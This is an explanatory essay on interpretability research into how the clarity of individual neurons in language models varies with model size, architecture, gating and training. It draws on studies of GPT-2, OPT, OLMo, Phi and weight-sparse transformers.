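Much of what researchers know about single neurons comes from GPT-2, which is far smaller than current models and has a simpler kind of neuron. How far those results apply to newer models depends on whether the share of clear neurons changes with size, architecture and training.

### Conflicting evidence on size

Gurnee and colleagues found a larger share of universal neurons in GPT2-small than in GPT2-medium, and suggest that such neurons may become rarer as models grow. They note that this would fit OpenAI's 2023 study, in which larger models had fewer neurons with good automatic descriptions, but they had too few models to settle the question.

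In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata takes nearly the opposite view, that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He also reports that models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave results similar to those for Qwen3-32B.

These claims could all be true, because a neuron can become easier for a person to name while doing worse on both older measures. Suppose a small model has one neuron for birds, which make up 1% of tokens, and a larger model has a neuron just for gulls, which make up 0.1%. If an automatic explainer describes both neurons as "birds", the description predicts the bird neuron perfectly, but its correlation with the gull neuron is only about 0.31, far below the 2023 study's threshold of about 0.7. The gull neuron could also fail the universality test if another training run had one neuron for all sea birds.

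The share of clear neurons can also fall while their number rises. If 4,000 of a small model's 10,000 neurons are clear, and 20,000 of a larger model's 100,000, the larger model has five times as many clear neurons but half the share. (In the GPT-2 comparison, the number of universal neurons fell as well as the share.)

Cammarata's figures are about 70% of neurons clear for GPT-2 XL, in Hindustan Times, and about 90% of poles clear for Qwen3-32B. Because they count different things, they don't necessarily show that clarity improves with size. If the poles are independent, about 81% of Qwen3-32B's neurons are clear at both poles. If a fifth of those neurons have unrelated jobs at their two poles, only about 65% of the model's neurons have a single job overall, which is less than in GPT-2 XL.

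The two models also differ in training text and activation function, so size might not explain the difference even if the counts were comparable. A controlled comparison would use models of several sizes with the same design and training text, and several random seeds at each size. The same judges would rate neurons from every model by one standard, without knowing which model each neuron came from.

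Researchers comparing models of different sizes would have to decide what counts as the same training. A small and a large model trained on the same amount of text will not predict equally well, so a difference in their share of clear neurons could come from size or from how much each has learned. Comparing checkpoints with equal loss, as well as checkpoints trained on equal amounts of text, would help to separate the two.

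### Dead neurons and word detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues compared models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive inputs unchanged. Each neuron's output is therefore either zero or positive, so researchers can count how often it fires without choosing a threshold.

Many neurons never fired on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the neurons were "dead" in this way. Nearly all models had dead neurons only in the first half of their layers, and larger models had more of them. Some of these neurons may respond to something very rare. A neuron that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of not firing in 20 million.

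The share of clear neurons depends on whether the total includes dead neurons, which never fire. If 700 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are dead and 150 are clear, the clear ones make up 15% of all neurons but 50% of those that ever fire.

Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect particular tokens. They counted a neuron if it responded to at most five tokens, fired at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared, and had at least 95% of its activations on them. The tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Larger models had more of these neurons, and the largest model had 5,351.

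That is only about 0.2% of the largest model's roughly 2.4 million neurons, but the very strict definition excludes any neuron that depends on context. The detectors in each layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered mostly different tokens, for a total of more than 10,000. Neurons that detect sequences of two or three tokens showed the same trends.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with simple patterns, such as words, and that a larger model has enough neurons to give more of these patterns their own neuron. Later layers deal with a much larger number of fine-grained meanings, so few of these can have a dedicated neuron. For early layers, this supports Cammarata's claim about narrower neurons, but the study doesn't test the claim for later layers.

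Over 80% of the token detectors also push the residual stream away from the tokens they detect. One neuron that fires on "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". The stream starts with a representation of the current token and has to end with a prediction of the next one, so removing the current token is useful.

Position neurons changed with size in a different way. Voita and colleagues selected them by their mutual information with position, using a cutoff of 0.05. (With natural logarithms, a neuron that fires at 70% of positions in the first half of a text and 30% in the second scores about 0.08 and passes.) In the smallest model, ten neurons in the second layer each fire in their own set of position ranges and together cover every position with no redundancy. This repeating pattern was the most common kind among position neurons in models below 6.7 billion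 parameters, but no neurons in the larger models had it. Larger models seem to depend less on exact position, so a clear kind of neuron can disappear as a model improves.

Training length also matters. In a small model that Voita and colleagues trained, neurons showed the repeating pattern after 300,000 batches of text but not after 50,000 or 150,000.

The 350-million-parameter model didn't follow the trend with size. It had no dead neurons, and its neurons didn't specialise in a few tokens as those in the other models did. It applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP block, while the other models apply it before. The cause is uncertain with only one such model, but the exception suggests that a small change in design can matter more than a large change in size.

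### Neurons that can push both ways

A ReLU or GELU neuron pushes the residual stream almost entirely in one direction, while the gated neurons in most current models, including Llama and Gemma, can push it in either that direction or the opposite one.

A gated neuron can be more precise than an ordinary one because its two input vectors can detect the same concept in different ways. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. Suppose the gate's input vector is (1, 0), the other is (0, 1), and the concept lies along (1, 1). If the stream is (3, 3), it matches both vectors and the activation is about 8.6. If the stream is (3, 0), it matches only the gate's vector, so the activation is zero. An ordinary neuron with the input vector (1, 0) would respond equally to both streams.

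But if the stream is (3, −1), the gated neuron's activation is about −2.9, so its output points in the opposite direction. The text that causes this may have nothing to do with the concept, so the second direction can also add an unrelated meaning to the neuron.

Gerstner and Schütze found both possibilities in OLMo-7B. One neuron in layer 28 promotes "well", and its strongest positive activation in their sample was on "Oh" just before "well". A neuron in layer 31 affects the word "again". Its strong positive activations often come before "meanwhile" or "instead", where it may stop the model from choosing "again". Its strong negative activations have no obvious connection to "again". The researchers chose both neurons because their effects on the vocabulary were especially clear, so a random sample would probably contain more cases like the second.

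They also compared input and output weights in 12 gated models. An enrichment neuron adds to a direction it detects, and a depletion neuron subtracts from it. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25% of neurons have an output vector that points roughly along or against one of their input vectors (a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5), and the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons add to a direction they detect, but only when the gate also detects something else.

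In all 12 models, enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, while the last layers tend towards depletion. GPT-2 instead has most of its depletion neurons in early layers, and early token detectors in OPT also suppress what they detect. GPT-2 may therefore be a poor guide to what neurons do at a given depth in newer models. Gating may not be the cause of this difference, since the newer models differ in other ways too. The classification doesn't show how many neurons are clear, because a neuron can strengthen a direction that has no recognisable meaning.

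### Prediction and suppression neurons in other families

Some patterns from GPT-2 do hold in other model families. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) counted prediction and suppression neurons in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of each model and were most common about 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final layers.

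The order was the same across model families, but the shares differed widely. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of neurons per layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, which is 5 to 8 times the shares in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia. Size can't explain the gap, because the models cover similar ranges of size.

Training text may affect how many prediction neurons a model has. Phi-1 has fewer than the other Phi models, including Phi-1.5, which has the same size and architecture. Microsoft trained Phi-1 mainly for Python code and added a large amount of synthetic, textbook-like prose for Phi-1.5. These two models differ in fewer ways than models from different families do, but the comparison includes only one training run of each.

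A model with a high density of prediction or suppression neurons may still use several of them together for the same token. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used several of these neurons did better than those that used one.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found a broadly similar pattern in models that run the same block of layers several times. In most of these models, the prediction and suppression neurons are in the final layers, which run only once. But in Ouro, they are in the repeated block, so the same neurons act on every pass.

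### Training models to have clearer neurons

Some researchers have tried to make neurons clearer by changing how they build or train the model. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the usual activation function with SoLU, the softmax linear unit:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer, so each neuron's activation depends on how its input compares with the others. In a layer with four neurons, if a feature gives one neuron an input of 2.83 and the others 0, that neuron outputs 85% of its input. If the feature is spread over two neurons with inputs of 2 each, each outputs only 44% of its input, although the two input vectors have the same length. SoLU therefore favours features that have their own neuron.

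Evaluators looked at text on which each neuron fired strongly and judged whether they could quickly find a clear explanation for the firing. They saw 60 ordinary neurons and 60 SoLU neurons from each of five model sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. SoLU raised the share of clear neurons from 35% to 60%. With 300 neurons of each kind, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The same design could also compare model sizes, but with only 60 neurons of each kind per size, each share has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

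On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one that was 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the activation function restored the performance, but it may also have allowed the model to spread features across neurons again. In the example, LayerNorm brings both patterns back to the same length, so the spread-out feature is no longer weaker. Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU made some features clearer but hid others in small activations, which researchers would miss if they looked only at strong ones.

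*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a more recent approach in which training forces most weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections. A neuron that responded to several unrelated things would need connections for each, and few are available.

On a set of simple tasks, circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar loss. Removing a circuit's few components severely damaged performance on its task, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. The smaller circuits address a problem Arora and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, where a circuit could have few neurons but still need about 100,000 connections.

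*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tried to explain single weights. It found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of ordinary models. The paper counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, so the share among nonzero weights is more informative than the share among all weights.

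The drawback of weight-sparse models is that they keep only some language ability, according to the same study. Matching their loss to that of an ordinary model makes the comparison of circuits fair, but the drawback remains because the ordinary model could be much smaller or take less compute to run.

### What special training implies about ordinary models

These experiments show that the share of clear neurons can change, but not that ordinary neurons combine unrelated things. The evaluators in the SoLU study had to find an explanation quickly, so some of the 65% of ordinary neurons that failed may have had one meaning that took longer to see. A SoLU neuron could also pass because its other meanings had moved to weaker activations.

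The loss of capability is some evidence for superposition, since a model that benefits from sharing neurons among features should do worse when it can't. But the methods also restrict the model in other ways. For example, setting most weights to zero would make many computations harder even if every feature already had its own neuron. To separate these effects, researchers could compare a weight-sparse model with one that has equally few nonzero weights but no pressure towards clear neurons.

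Making neurons clearer may not always make a model less capable. Schug (2026) reports in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* that a model can become both more interpretable and more computationally efficient by using only a tiny fraction of its many neurons for each token and removing the activation function from those neurons. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 also had clearer neurons after general improvements to its architecture, although this was an image model and he judged the neurons himself.

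A clear model built for research also doesn't explain the model people use. Gao and colleagues try to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their internal representations. The training requires predictions to stay accurate when some layers come from one model and some from the other. If changing one neuron in the sparse model has the expected effect when translated into the ordinary model, the ordinary model must respond to the feature that neuron represents. It could still spread the feature over many neurons, because a bridge can combine any number of them.
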